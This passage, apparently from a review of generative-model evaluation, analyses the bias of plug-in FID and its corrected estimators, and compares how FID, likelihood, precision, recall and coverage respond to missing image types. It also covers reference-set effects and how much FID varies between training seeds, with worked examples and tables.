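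The bias at 50,000 samples was 10.7 for model 1 and 21.4 for model 2. Model 1 has the smaller bias because its features vary less. Their variance is 0.34, compared with 0.75 in the reference distribution, and the Gaussian formula predicts a bias of 10.6 for these values.

Plug-in FID slightly favours models with too little variety. If a perfect model has 2,048 unit-variance features, reducing the standard deviation of every generated feature by a small percentage reduces the bias by about the same percentage, while the true distance grows only with the square of the reduction. At 50,000 images, the model with the best expected score has standard deviations about 0.5% too small. Bińkowski and colleagues prove a similar result for a single feature.

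The wrong-order example shows that FID can misrank two models, but not how often this happens. The true FIDs of the two models differ by less than 1%, and both are hundreds of times higher than those of good image generators. The simulated features also lack the many low-variance directions that keep the bias small for Inception features.

In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) trained two GANs with the same architecture on the same celebrity portraits. Which GAN had the lower FID depended on the number of images used to compute it. They also found that the bias differed greatly between several well-known GANs, but those models generated different kinds of images, so there would be no reason to compare their FIDs. They conclude from these results that one should never compare models by plug-in FID, even with the same number of images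 for each. The later measurements on ImageNet don't support such a strict rule.

### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

The leading part of the bias is K/n, where K depends on the model but not on the number of images. Plotted against 1/n, the plug-in FID is therefore nearly a straight line, and its value at 1/n = 0 is the FID for infinitely many images. Chong and Forsyth used this to define FID∞:

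1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their features once.
2. Choose a series of sample sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000. Later work uses 15.
3. For each size, shuffle the features, take that many, and compute the plug-in FID.
4. Fit a straight line to these FIDs as a function of 1/n, and read off its value at zero.

In principle, two sample sizes are enough to estimate a model's true FID. Suppose the true FID is 2 and the plug-in FID with N images is too high by K/N, where K is 30,000. The plug-in FID is then 5 with 10,000 images and 3.5 with 20,000. Doubling the second value and subtracting the first recovers the true FID, 2 × 3.5 − 5 = 2. Using more sample sizes reduces the effect of random error.

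The method needs no extra images and adds less than a second of computation. Its estimate for infinitely many images can't be checked directly, so Chong and Forsyth tested a smaller extrapolation. They used 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and the predictions were close to the actual values for all the GANs they tried.

They also suggest replacing the generator's random inputs with a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills the space more evenly than random points do. At 50,000 images, this lowered the standard deviation of one GAN's FID from 0.058 to 0.044 but hardly changed that of another.

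FID∞ corrects only for the limited number of generated images. If the reference set is small, noise in the real statistics still adds distance.

The straight line is also an approximation, because the bias includes smaller terms in 1/n² and higher powers of 1/n. For identical unit-variance Gaussians, the 1/n² term is about d³/(32n²). With 2,048 features, it is only 0.1 at 50,000 images but almost 11 at 5,000, the smallest size in the fit. These terms make the relationship curved, so a straight-line extrapolation can overshoot. In the simulation with 5,000 features and a true distance of 5, FID∞ averaged −9.1, although a squared distance cannot be negative.

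### Newer estimators

Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no estimator of FID is unbiased, meaning right on average, for every distribution. They consider a model that draws a share α of its images from one distribution and the rest from another. The expected value of any estimator based on n images is a polynomial in α, because each image introduces one factor of α or 1 − α. But the true FID includes the standard deviation of the mixture, which is the square root of a quadratic in α and generally not a polynomial, so the two can't agree for every α. One can still make the bias very small, and the proof leaves open whether an unbiased estimator exists for features that are exactly Gaussian.

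Chen and colleagues worked out how the error grows with the number of features d and shrinks with the number of images n. They assume Gaussian features, exactly known reference statistics and a fixed limit on the variances. In the worst case, the bias of plug-in FID is of order d²/n, and its variance is of order d/n + d²/n². These rates leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate how many images are needed for a given accuracy.

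| Method | Error with n images | Images needed for a fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in FID | √(d/n) + d²/n | d² |
| FID∞ | √(d/n) + d³/n² | d^1.5 |
| VALE, order 2 | √(d/n) + d⁴/n³ | d^1.33 |
| RTD | √(d/n) | d |

The first term is random error and the second is bias. Doubling the number of features multiplies the bias of plug-in FID by four and the bias of FID∞ by eight, so FID∞ has the smaller bias only when there are enough images relative to the number of features. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on RTD's growth rate.

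VALE extends FID∞. At order 2, it fits a curve with a 1/n² term instead of a straight line, which cancels the next part of the bias. It also gives less weight to FIDs computed from small samples, because they are noisier.

Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD) removes the bias in a different way. Its idea is easier to see in a simpler problem, estimating the square of an unknown mean. Squaring the sample mean gives a result that is too high on average, because the sampling error is multiplied by itself. If you instead multiply the means of two halves of the data, the errors are independent and their product averages zero. RTD uses some of the images for a rough estimate of the generated covariance, then writes the FID as a series of corrections to that estimate. It computes each correction by multiplying results from separate batches of images, so no batch's error is multiplied by itself.

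### Measured errors on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on seven ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. They generated 550,000 images with each. The first 300,000 provided a reference value for the true FID, computed with RTD, and the rest formed five separate test sets of 50,000. For each generator they took the median absolute error over the five sets. The table shows the average over the seven generators:

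| Images | Plug-in FID | FID∞ | VALE, order 2 | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

FID∞ removes most of the bias at every sample size. RTD is the most accurate method at 50,000 images but fails completely at 10,000, where it computes its rough estimate from only 6,000 images. That is too few for 2,048 features, so the series of corrections becomes unstable. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD for the usual 50,000 images and VALE for small samples.

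The small differences between the corrected methods are less certain than they look in the table. When Chen and colleagues applied FID∞ to random sets of 50,000 drawn from the 300,000 reference images, its root-mean-square error was only 0.037. The error on separate images was almost four times as large. Overlap with the reference images lowers the error a little, but probably not enough to explain this gap. A difference between the two pools of images may have added about 0.1 to the error of every corrected method. This uncertainty hardly affects the figures for plug-in FID.

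Bias can change a ranking only if it differs between models, and here it differed very little. The standard deviation of the plug-in error across the seven generators was 0.13 at 10,000 images and 0.03 at 50,000. At 50,000 images, the biases of two such generators would typically differ by about 0.04, no more than the random scatter between two sets of images from the same generator. Bias could easily reverse the ranking of two models whose true FIDs are 0.02 apart, but not of two that are 0.5 apart.

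The published scores of these generators support this. Here they are next to the reference values from RTD:

| Generator | Resolution | Published FID | FID without bias | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 64 | 1.51 | 1.94 | −0.43 |
| DDO/EDM2-S | 64 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 256 | 2.30 | 1.58 | 0.72 |
| VAR-d30 | 256 | 1.73 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 512 | 2.41 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
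| DDO/EDM2-L | 512 | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| VAR-d36 | 512 | 2.63 | 1.96 | 0.67 |

Removing the bias doesn't change the order of the models at any resolution. Six of the seven published scores are higher than the corrected ones by 0.57 to 0.72, which is about the size of the measured bias. StyleGAN-XL's published score at the lowest resolution is lower than its corrected score. Bias can't cause that, so the two evaluations probably differed in some other way, such as the reference set or the resizing.

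Bias distorts how much better one model appears to be than another. At 512 pixels, the published FID of VAR-d36 is 2.2 times that of DDO/EDM2-L, but without the bias it is 3.1 times as high. For the best models, bias makes up about half or more of the published score. A perfect ImageNet generator would still score around 0.6 with 50,000 images, so percentage improvements in plug-in FID are hard to interpret near that level.

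Relative to the true distance, the bias is smaller with other feature extractors. For DDO/EDM2-L at 50,000 images, the average plug-in error is almost as large as the true distance with Inception features, but about 17% of it with DINOv2 and 2% with CLIP.

These seven generators are all strong models trained on the same dataset, so their features probably have similar covariances. The bias may differ more between weak models or between a weak model and a strong one, which may be why FID∞ had a clearer advantage in Betzalel and colleagues' experiment.

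A difference in sample size can change FID more than a difference between models does. The same ImageNet generator scores about 3 points better with 50,000 images than with 10,000. As Chong and Forsyth noted, some papers reported FID from 10,000 images and others from 50,000, and comparing these scores can make an inferior model look much better.

But when sample sizes match, bias explains little of the large swings described earlier. Nichol and Dhariwal's two ImageNet models had equal likelihoods, but their FIDs differed by more than 37 points. If their biases were about 3.6, as for the seven generators at 10,000 images, correcting for them would leave nearly all of that gap. The rise of almost 5 points among the merged CIFAR-10 models of Esfandiari and colleagues is also far too large to come from differences in bias.

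### Scores without this bias

KID doesn't have this bias. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared real bedrooms with real bedrooms and real portraits with real portraits, KID was 0.000 both times. With only 2,000 images, KID between the two parts of CIFAR-10 was also close to zero, while FID was still large. The computation KID needs grows with the square of the number of images, because it compares them in pairs, so they averaged it over 100 random subsets of 1,000 images.

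An unbiased score can still miss differences when the sample is small. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) cites a proof that, with many features and few samples, tests using a Gaussian kernel mainly detect differences in the means and variances of individual features. CMMD uses this kind of kernel, so with a realistic number of images it may compare little more than FID does.

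Likelihood has neither problem, because the model assigns each test image its log-likelihood independently of the others. For a fixed model and randomly chosen test images, the average is right in expectation with ten images or ten thousand. Only the random error changes. If σ is the standard deviation of the log-likelihood between images, the standard error is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

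Suppose bits per dimension vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the mean is 0.005 with 10,000 test images and 0.01 with 2,500, but the expected score is the same. Comparing two models on the same test images is even more precise, because an image that is hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the other, so most of the variation cancels in the difference.

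With plug-in FID, going from 10,000 to 50,000 images reduces the random error by a factor of about 2.2 and the bias by a factor of at least 5. But the bias starts out so much larger that it still dominates at any practical sample size. Given the ImageNet figures for bias and a random error of about 0.05 at 50,000 images, it would take roughly eight million images for the bias to become as small as the random error.

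## How do FID and likelihood respond to missing or over-represented kinds of image?

A model whose images all look real can still have a high FID if it makes some kinds of image too often and others too rarely. Likelihood hardly changes when the proportions shift, but it can fall sharply when a model leaves out one kind of image altogether.

### A feature with two groups

Suppose half of all real images show indoor scenes, half show outdoor scenes, and one feature separates the two groups. Its values follow a bell curve with variance 1, centered at +10 for indoor scenes and −10 for outdoor scenes. Over all real images, the feature has mean 0 and variance 1 + 10² = 101.

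Now take a model that matches the real images within each group but makes 60% indoor scenes and 40% outdoor scenes. The mean becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 and the variance 101 − 2² = 97, so

$$FID = 2^2 + \big(\sqrt{101}-\sqrt{97}\big)^2 = 4.04$$

The groups practically don't overlap, so the forward KL depends only on their shares:

$$KL = \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} = 0.020 \text{ nats}$$

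For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 0.00001 bits per dimension, far too little to appear in a published likelihood. The FID of 4 is twice the total FID of good CIFAR-10 models. The table continues the example to the complete loss of outdoor scenes:

| Indoor / outdoor share | Forward KL, nats | Loss in bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 4.0 |
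| 75 / 25 | 0.14 | 0.00007 | 26.8 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.51 | 0.0002 | 79.7 |
| 99 / 1 | 1.6 | 0.0008 | 157.2 |
| 99.9 / 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.0013 | 178.2 |
| Indoor bell curve only | 99 | 0.047 | 181.9 |
| Indoor only, zero probability for outdoor | infinite | infinite | 181.9 |

The last two rows differ only far from +10. A bell curve around +10 still gives values near −10 a tiny probability, so the forward KL is finite.

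FID rises by about 4 both when the share of outdoor scenes falls from 50% to 40% and when it falls from 0.1% to zero. The forward KL rises by only 0.02 nats in the first case but by at least 96 nats in the second. Likelihood therefore reacts less than FID to changed proportions and more to outright loss. The loss has to be almost total, because the mixture argument above shows that likelihood falls little if a group keeps even a small share of the output.

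The separation of 20 is only illustrative, and FID depends heavily on it. If the groups lie at +a and −a, and the model moves a share δ of its output from one to the other, then for small δ

$$FID \approx 4a^2\delta^2, \qquad KL \approx 2\delta^2 \text{ nats}$$

as long as the groups don't overlap. Doubling the separation quadruples the FID and leaves the KL unchanged. In Lee and Kim's analysis of Stable Diffusion, the feature direction that contributed most to FID had a variance of about 6. Two groups with that total variance, and a variance of 1 within each, would lie at about ±2.2, and a 60/40 split would add only 0.2 to the FID. But real kinds of image differ in many features at once, and the contributions add up. The 4a² in the formula then becomes the squared distance between the two groups' average feature vectors.

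Most models with a likelihood give every image some probability, so in practice their forward KL is finite. GANs often do lose kinds of image, but they have no likelihood that could be used to detect this. In *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models*, Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019) roughly estimated one for a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. They kept the generator fixed, added pixel noise to its output, and trained a second network to estimate a bound on the likelihood. The GAN scored about 7.0 bits per dimension, against 4.4 for a VAE with the same architecture, while its FID was 31.4 against the VAE's 171. The GAN therefore had the worse likelihood but the better FID. Missing kinds of image only partly explain this, because a GAN's images also fill just a thin slice of pixel space, which lowers the likelihood even of images that closely resemble its output.

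### Adding and removing classes

FID stays the same when the real and generated images are swapped. If all real images were indoor scenes and the model made both kinds equally often, the FID would again be 181.9. The forward KL would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the model would give half its probability to indoor scenes.

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) tested this with real photographs. The reference set contained the first five classes of CIFAR-10, and the comparison sets contained the first one, two, three and so on, up to all ten. FID fell until the sets matched at five classes, then rose again. The four-class and six-class sets had similar FIDs, although one lacked a kind of image and the other had an extra one. Likelihood would separate these cases easily, because a perfect model of six equally common classes loses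 log₂(6/5), or 0.26 bits per image, on the five-class data, while a model that gives the fifth class zero probability has an infinite forward KL.

*Improving the Evaluation of Generative Models with Fuzzy Logic* (2020) compared a reference set containing half of a dataset's classes with a test set in which those classes were replaced one at a time by the other half. FID rose almost linearly on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it levelled off after three replacements, possibly because some CIFAR-10 classes resemble each other. If the replacements followed the dataset's usual order, the last two added ships and trucks, whose average features may be fairly close to those of the airplanes and cars already removed.

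Proportions can also drift during training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) describes generators retrained repeatedly on their own filtered output. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the filter selected images using a classifier's probability that they were airplanes. FID rose sharply, then levelled off when the share of airplanes reached its maximum. Precision also increased, so the individual images had probably not got worse. The paper attributes most of the rise in FID to the unequal class proportions. This fits the two-group example, but the evidence is a correlation, because the experiment did not restore the proportions. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did adjust the proportions in the StyleGAN2 experiment described earlier, and this lowered FID.

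FID can also be completely unaffected by a change in the kinds of image, as with the earlier feature that equals either 3 or 7. In the two-group example, a model whose feature follows a single bell curve with mean 0 and variance 101 has an FID of zero. Its forward KL is 1.6 nats, the same as for the 99/1 split, which has an FID of 157.

### Losing images at random

Lucas and colleagues found another kind of loss that FID barely registers. They deleted CIFAR-10 training images at random and computed the FID between the remaining images and the full set of 50,000:

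| Images kept | Inception Score | FID | 26,300 × (1/n − 1/50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 11.34 | 0 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 11.34 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 30,000 | 11.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 20,000 | 11.35 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 11.32 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 5,000 | 11.21 | 4.82 | 4.73 |
| 2,500 | 11.04 | 10.48 | 9.99 |

With 80% of the images removed, FID was only 2.10, while typical GANs at the time scored around 20. Lucas and colleagues conclude that image quality dominates both FID and the Inception Score.

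Random deletion leaves the means and covariances almost unchanged because it removes images of every kind at the same rate. Deleting 80% of the 50,000 images in the two-group example at random would typically change the share of indoor scenes by less than half a percentage point, and the expected FID on that feature is about 0.008. Deleting all the outdoor scenes removes fewer images but gives an FID of 182.

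The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, shows where the small increases in FID come from. When the n images are a random part of the 50,000 reference images, plug-in FID's usual bias of about K/n shrinks to K × (1/n − 1/50,000), since it must vanish when n reaches 50,000. With K set to 26,300, this formula reproduces the first five FIDs to two decimals and comes close to the other two. The same K gives a usual bias, K/n, of about 0.5 at 50,000 images, similar to the 0.6 measured on ImageNet. The FIDs of the thinned sets are therefore what one would expect from ordinary samples of the same number of real images, and they don't measure the lost variety separately from sampling error.

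Lucas and colleagues add that bits per dimension, unlike FID, would respond to such a loss, but they didn't measure it. Whether it would respond depends on what kind of model the thinned set represents. A lookup table of stored images has infinite bits per dimension on unseen images, whether it holds 10,000 images or all 50,000. A model trained on 10,000 images that generalizes beyond them would lose only a finite amount of likelihood, and possibly little.

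FID also responds weakly when variety disappears within each class. If the model in the two-group example made only one indoor and one outdoor scene, with feature values of exactly +10 and −10, the variance would fall from 101 to 100 and the FID on that feature would be 0.0025. *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) tested a milder case by gradually reducing the variety within classes. The class averages hardly moved, and FID responded less than a version of FID computed within each class.

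FID responded when *Quality Evaluation of GANs Using Cross Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) reduced each class to between 30 and 100 distinct images and repeated them to restore the dataset's original size. This is consistent with the results on random deletion. For CIFAR-10, 100 images in each of ten classes make 1,000 distinct images, and the formula in the table would give an FID of about 26. Random loss of variety thus becomes visible in FID only when few distinct images remain.

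### Separating precision from recall

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed precision and recall to distinguish poor images from missing ones. They split the real distribution P and the model's distribution Q into a shared part μ and remainders:

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

Here α is the precision and β the recall. The remainder ν_P contains what the model misses, and ν_Q what it generates in error or in excess. Different choices of μ give different pairs of precision and recall, which form a curve. A model that generates only indoor scenes has a precision of 1 but a recall of at most 0.5. With the 60/40 split, the possible pairs include a precision of 1 with a recall of 0.83, a precision and recall of 0.9, and a precision of 0.8 with a recall of 1. The curve therefore reflects wrong proportions as well as missing kinds of image.

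To estimate it, Sajjadi and colleagues sort the Inception features of real and generated images together into 20 clusters and compare how many images from each set fall into each cluster. They applied the method to two GANs trained on handwritten digits, both with an FID of 49. One made clear images of only some digits, and the other made poor images of all ten. The GAN with the clear digits had higher precision at recall levels below about 0.6, and the other had higher precision above that level. In a larger comparison on pictures of clothes, VAEs generally had lower precision or higher recall than seven types of GAN. This matches the expectation that models trained on likelihood cover the data broadly but produce more bad images.

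The neighbour-based version of precision and recall from 2019, described in the first section, gives one number for each. Its recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the model's output, regardless of how often the model produces each kind. In principle, it is 1 for the 60/40 split and 0.5 when outdoor scenes disappear. In this respect, recall behaves more like likelihood than like FID.

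Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used precision and recall to compare four versions of StyleGAN that differed in training time and truncation. Truncation keeps a generator's random inputs close to their average, which makes typical images better but less varied. Two of the versions had nearly the same FID, but one made good portraits with somewhat reduced variety, while nearly all the portraits from the other were visibly broken. Their precision differed clearly. The version with the best FID made more varied portraits than the good one, but some of its faces were distorted. When the researchers compared different training configurations, FID again mostly favoured high recall over high precision.

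This seems to contradict Lucas and colleagues' conclusion that quality dominates FID, but the two experiments removed variety in different ways. Random deletion keeps the spread of the features, whereas truncation shrinks it and shifts the averages. FID can therefore be sensitive to truncation while barely responding to random deletion.

The effect of missing variation on FID also depends on how much the real images vary. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, had very low recall for lemons and broccoli but quite good FIDs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues explain that these classes vary little, so missing much of their variation adds little to the FID. For a single Gaussian feature with a real standard deviation of 2, a model with half that standard deviation has an FID of 1. If the real standard deviation is 0.2 and the model's is again half, the FID is 0.01. The forward KL is 0.81 nats in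 both cases because it depends on the ratio of the two standard deviations, not on their size.

### When recall fails

Recall can stay high while most kinds of image nearly disappear. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* tested recall on data with ten clusters, gradually moving the generated points from nine clusters into the tenth. Recall hardly changed until the tenth cluster held 90% of the generated points. A similar test on handwritten digits gave the same result. Recall uses a sphere around each generated image that reaches to its third-nearest generated neighbour. Where generated images become rare, these spheres grow and still enclose the real images around them. Recall can also be too low. For two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, although both should be close to 1.

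The paper proposes two replacements, density and coverage, both calculated from spheres drawn only around real images. Density is the average number of these spheres that each generated image falls into, divided by k, the number of neighbours that sets each sphere's size. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their sphere. A real image is uncovered only when its k nearest neighbours in the combined set are all real. If the real and generated distributions are identical, the probability of this is about 1/2^k, so with k = 5 the expected coverage is 0.97. Coverage declined gradually in both tests in which recall stayed high.

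The same paper compares coverage with a likelihood-based score for a VAE trained on handwritten digits. Truncating the hidden vectors changed the negative log-likelihood only from 41.4 to 40.2, a slight improvement, while coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291. Density stayed at about 0.21, so the model lost variety without gaining realism. But this score measures only how well the VAE reconstructs a test image from its hidden vector, so it doesn't show how the full likelihood of the image would have changed.

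A related weakness of coverage is that one generated image can count for many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) avoids this by pairing each real image with at most one generated image inside its sphere and finding the largest possible number of pairs. Its main score is the share of real images that have a partner. In the two-group example with a 60/40 split, this would be 0.9, because pairing every generated outdoor scene still leaves a fifth of the real ones without a partner.

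In one CIFAR-10 test, which moved samples from some classes into others, the new score had an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for coverage and 0.25 for recall. This comparison favours the new score because the target falls as soon as the class proportions become unequal. Recall is meant to measure only whether each kind of image is present, so it should stay high until a class disappears.

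Perhaps no single measure handles every case. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, put six pairs of precision-like and recall-like measures through simple tests with known answers. In one test, the real data formed two clusters and the generated data formed one wide cluster that covered both. None of the six measures of variety behaved as required. Räisä and colleagues advise against using any of these measures to judge a single model in absolute terms. Their tests show that the measures can fail, but because the data are artificial, they don't show how often this happens with photographs.

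### How the reference set changes the result

Whether FID rewards better individual images or wider variety depends partly on the real images chosen for comparison. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at eight settings from 15 to 50 denoising steps. They used six reference sets and generated one image for each real image, from a matching caption, class name or prompt. Individual image quality, measured with ImageReward, generally rose with the number of steps. The trained network was the same throughout, so its likelihood did not change.

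With more steps, FID fell for the two sets of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but rose for ImageNet and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Flickr30K. One feature direction accounts for much of the increase on COCO, as described earlier. The result for MJHQ-30K, a collection of Midjourney-generated images, was in between.

Lee and Pak then checked how closely FID followed precision and recall. The R² values in the table give the share of the variation in FID across the eight settings that a linear fit on precision or recall explains. Neighbour distance is the typical distance from a real image to its 80th-nearest neighbour in Inception features. Lee and Pak report it as a logarithm, and the values here are converted back to distances.

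| Reference set | Neighbour distance | FID with more steps | R² with precision | R² with recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 10.6 | Fell | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| FFHQ | 11.9 | Fell | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| COCO | 14.4 | Rose | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | 14.6 | Rose | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| MJHQ-30K | 15.5 | In between | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Flickr30K | 16.4 | Rose | 0.31 | 0.85 |

FID followed precision more closely than recall for the faces, and the reverse was true for the three datasets on which FID rose. Lee and Pak infer that FID gives more weight to variety when the real images are widely spread. FID can then get worse as individual images improve, if the model covers less of the reference set. But R² doesn't show the direction of a relationship, and all these scores may drift as the number of steps increases. With only eight settings per dataset, the difference between 0.68 and 0.83 for COCO is weak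 evidence that recall matters more than precision.

FID's response to more steps varies between datasets. How tightly the real images cluster explains 71% of this variation, and the number of directions over which their features spread explains 66%. The response also differed between datasets when Lee and Pak replaced FID with KID or used DINOv2 features. Clustering explained 76% of the variation with KID and 83% with DINOv2, so the effect is not limited to Inception features or the Gaussian formula.

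These percentages come from only six datasets, two of which contain only faces, so they may largely reflect a contrast between faces and everything else. Neighbour distance doesn't order the other four correctly. MJHQ-30K is more spread out than COCO and ImageNet, but FID rose less clearly on it. Neighbour distance also depends on the number of images, and FFHQ has 70,000, compared with about 30,000 for most of the others.

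All the images came from one generator with one sampling method. Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion may fit faces less well than everyday scenes, which could explain part of the pattern. They also analyse a simplified mathematical model in which the generated features equal the real ones plus noise. In this model, the spread of the real features changes how strongly FID responds to the noise, but more noise always raises FID, so the model doesn't explain why FID got worse on some datasets as the images improved.

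Lee and Pak suggest using tightly clustered reference sets such as FFHQ, or reporting the spread of the reference set alongside FID. Reporting the spread takes little work. But a set of portraits is a poor test for a general image generator. FID on FFHQ also depends largely on regions outside the face, as described earlier, so a falling FID there isn't firm evidence of better faces.

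## How much does FID vary between training runs and sampling settings?

Two networks trained on the same images with the same code but different random seeds have different FIDs. The FID of a single trained network also depends on the sampling settings, which usually don't affect its reported likelihood.

### Twenty-five networks from one recipe

For *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez trained several hundred networks on 256×256-pixel ImageNet photographs, using about 100,000 GPU-hours. The networks are Scalable Interpolant Transformers (SiT), which generate images by flow matching. In this study, a training seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the noise added to the images at each training step. A sampling seed fixes the noise from which a trained network generates its images.

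The main experiment used 25 networks of the second-smallest size, SiT-B, each trained for 400,000 steps with a different seed. Each network generated ten sets of 50,000 images without guidance. The 250 FIDs averaged 34.74 and ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.44 between the networks' average FIDs and typically 0.14 between the ten scores of one network.

Training seeds therefore account for about 91% of the variance of a single score, and error bars based on several sampling seeds cover only the other 9%. Generating more images would shrink the 0.14 from sampling but not the 0.44 from training. Random errors in individual images largely cancel over 50,000 images, but a systematic error in the network, such as generating one class slightly too often, affects every set it generates.

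Sampling variation is similar in size in other models. In *Shiva-DiT* (2026), which speeds up text-to-image models, FID had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.27 over five sampling seeds, depending on the configuration.

### Which random choices matter

To separate the sources of training variation, Dufour and colleagues trained more SiT-B networks, varying one source at a time. In a final control they fixed all three sources, leaving only differences caused by tiny rounding errors in computations spread over several GPUs.

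| What varied between networks | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.44 |
| Training noise | 0.34 |
| Initial weights | 0.29 |
| Order of the training images | 0.22 |
| Rounding errors only | 0.05 |

Rounding errors made the weights of most networks differ by 5% to 6% of the weights' size but hardly changed FID. Most of the 0.05 difference in FID is what one would expect from averaging ten noisy scores per network.

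The order of the other three sources is less certain. A standard deviation estimated from 25 networks has a standard error of about 14%, so 0.34 and 0.29 aren't clearly different. In an appendix condition where both the training noise and the image order varied, the spread was about 0.26, less than with training noise alone. Adding a source of randomness shouldn't reduce the spread on average, so these figures must depend considerably on chance or on the values at which the other sources were fixed.

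The variances of the three separate effects sum to 0.34² + 0.29² + 0.22² = 0.25, but the variance with everything varying is only 0.19. The two would be equal if the effects were independent and additive. Interactions could explain the excess. For example, if some initial weights do well only with a certain image order, the resulting variation appears both when only the weights vary and when only the order varies, so the sum counts it twice. With 25 networks per condition, the excess could also be due to chance.

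A larger experiment, which combined 10 sets of initial weights with 15 pairings of image order and training noise, gives better evidence that these factors interact. The set of weights with the best average FID ranked first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and the rank correlation between pairings averaged 0.36. Some initial weights are somewhat better than others, but a good set won't reliably do well in a new run.

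Runs that share their early training may differ much less. *NoiseRater* (2026), which selects the noise used in diffusion training, continued training from a single 400,000-step checkpoint with three different seeds. At an FID of about 60, the standard deviation was at most 0.13, or 0.2%, though three runs are too few to estimate it precisely.

### Larger models and longer training

Dufour and colleagues also trained four sizes of SiT for two million steps. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of FID across training seeds, as a percentage of the mean.

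| Model | Networks | Mean FID, 200,000 steps | Coefficient of variation | Mean FID, 2 million steps | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-S | 19 | 71.2 | 1.06% | 41.1 | 0.74% |
| SiT-B | 20 | 46.2 | 1.05% | 23.3 | 1.24% |
| SiT-L | 24 | 28.9 | 1.48% | 14.8 | 1.72% |
| SiT-XL | 25 | 27.5 | 1.61% | 14.5 | 1.42% |

Across all 76 combinations of size and checkpoint, the coefficient of variation stayed between 0.74% and 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. The absolute spread shrank with training, roughly in proportion to FID. Since FID is a squared distance, a 1.3% spread in FID corresponds to about 0.65% in the distance.

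All the FIDs in the table are above 14, whereas the ImageNet generators in the earlier comparison of sample-size bias had published scores between about 1 and 3. The study doesn't measure seed variation at scores that low. It also covers only one family of models on one dataset, and the paper warns against treating 1.3% as a universal constant.

A small difference in FID can correspond to a lot of computing time, because FID falls slowly late in training. For each model size, Dufour and colleagues took the worst network's FID at two million steps and checked when the best network first reached it. For SiT-S this took 1.6 million steps, a speedup of 1.25 times. For SiT-XL, the text gives one million steps and a speedup of 2.0 times, while a table in the appendix gives 1.82, a difference of one checkpoint. These figures compare the best and worst of about 20 runs, so two randomly chosen runs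 would usually differ less. But someone who trained many networks and reported only the best could appear to have found a much faster training method.

Early FIDs don't reliably identify the best run. The rank correlation between the networks' FIDs at 200,000 steps and at two million was between 0.39 and 0.61, depending on the model size. The correlation with the FIDs at two million steps didn't reach 0.65 to 0.81 until about 1.1 million steps.

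### Other scores for the same networks

The appendix of *The FID Lottery* gives five other scores for the 25 SiT-B networks:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation, training seeds | Standard deviation, sampling seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 34.74 | 0.438 | 0.137 | 3.2 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | 708.6 | 6.11 | 1.27 | 4.8 |
| Density | 0.442 | 0.0053 | 0.0037 | 1.4 |
| Precision | 0.485 | 0.0032 | 0.0028 | 1.1 |
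| Coverage | 0.224 | 0.0018 | 0.0016 | 1.1 |
| Recall | 0.314 | 0.0012 | 0.0044 | 0.3 |

The differences between networks also appear with DINOv2 features. Fréchet distances computed with DINOv2 and Inception features ranked the 25 networks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so the lucky networks produced features closer to those of the reference set in both feature spaces.

Recall behaves differently because each new set of generated images changes its spheres but not those of the other three neighbour-based scores. Sampling alone would give averages of ten recall scores a standard deviation of about 0.0014, slightly more than the 0.0012 observed between networks. This experiment therefore provides no evidence that retraining changes recall.

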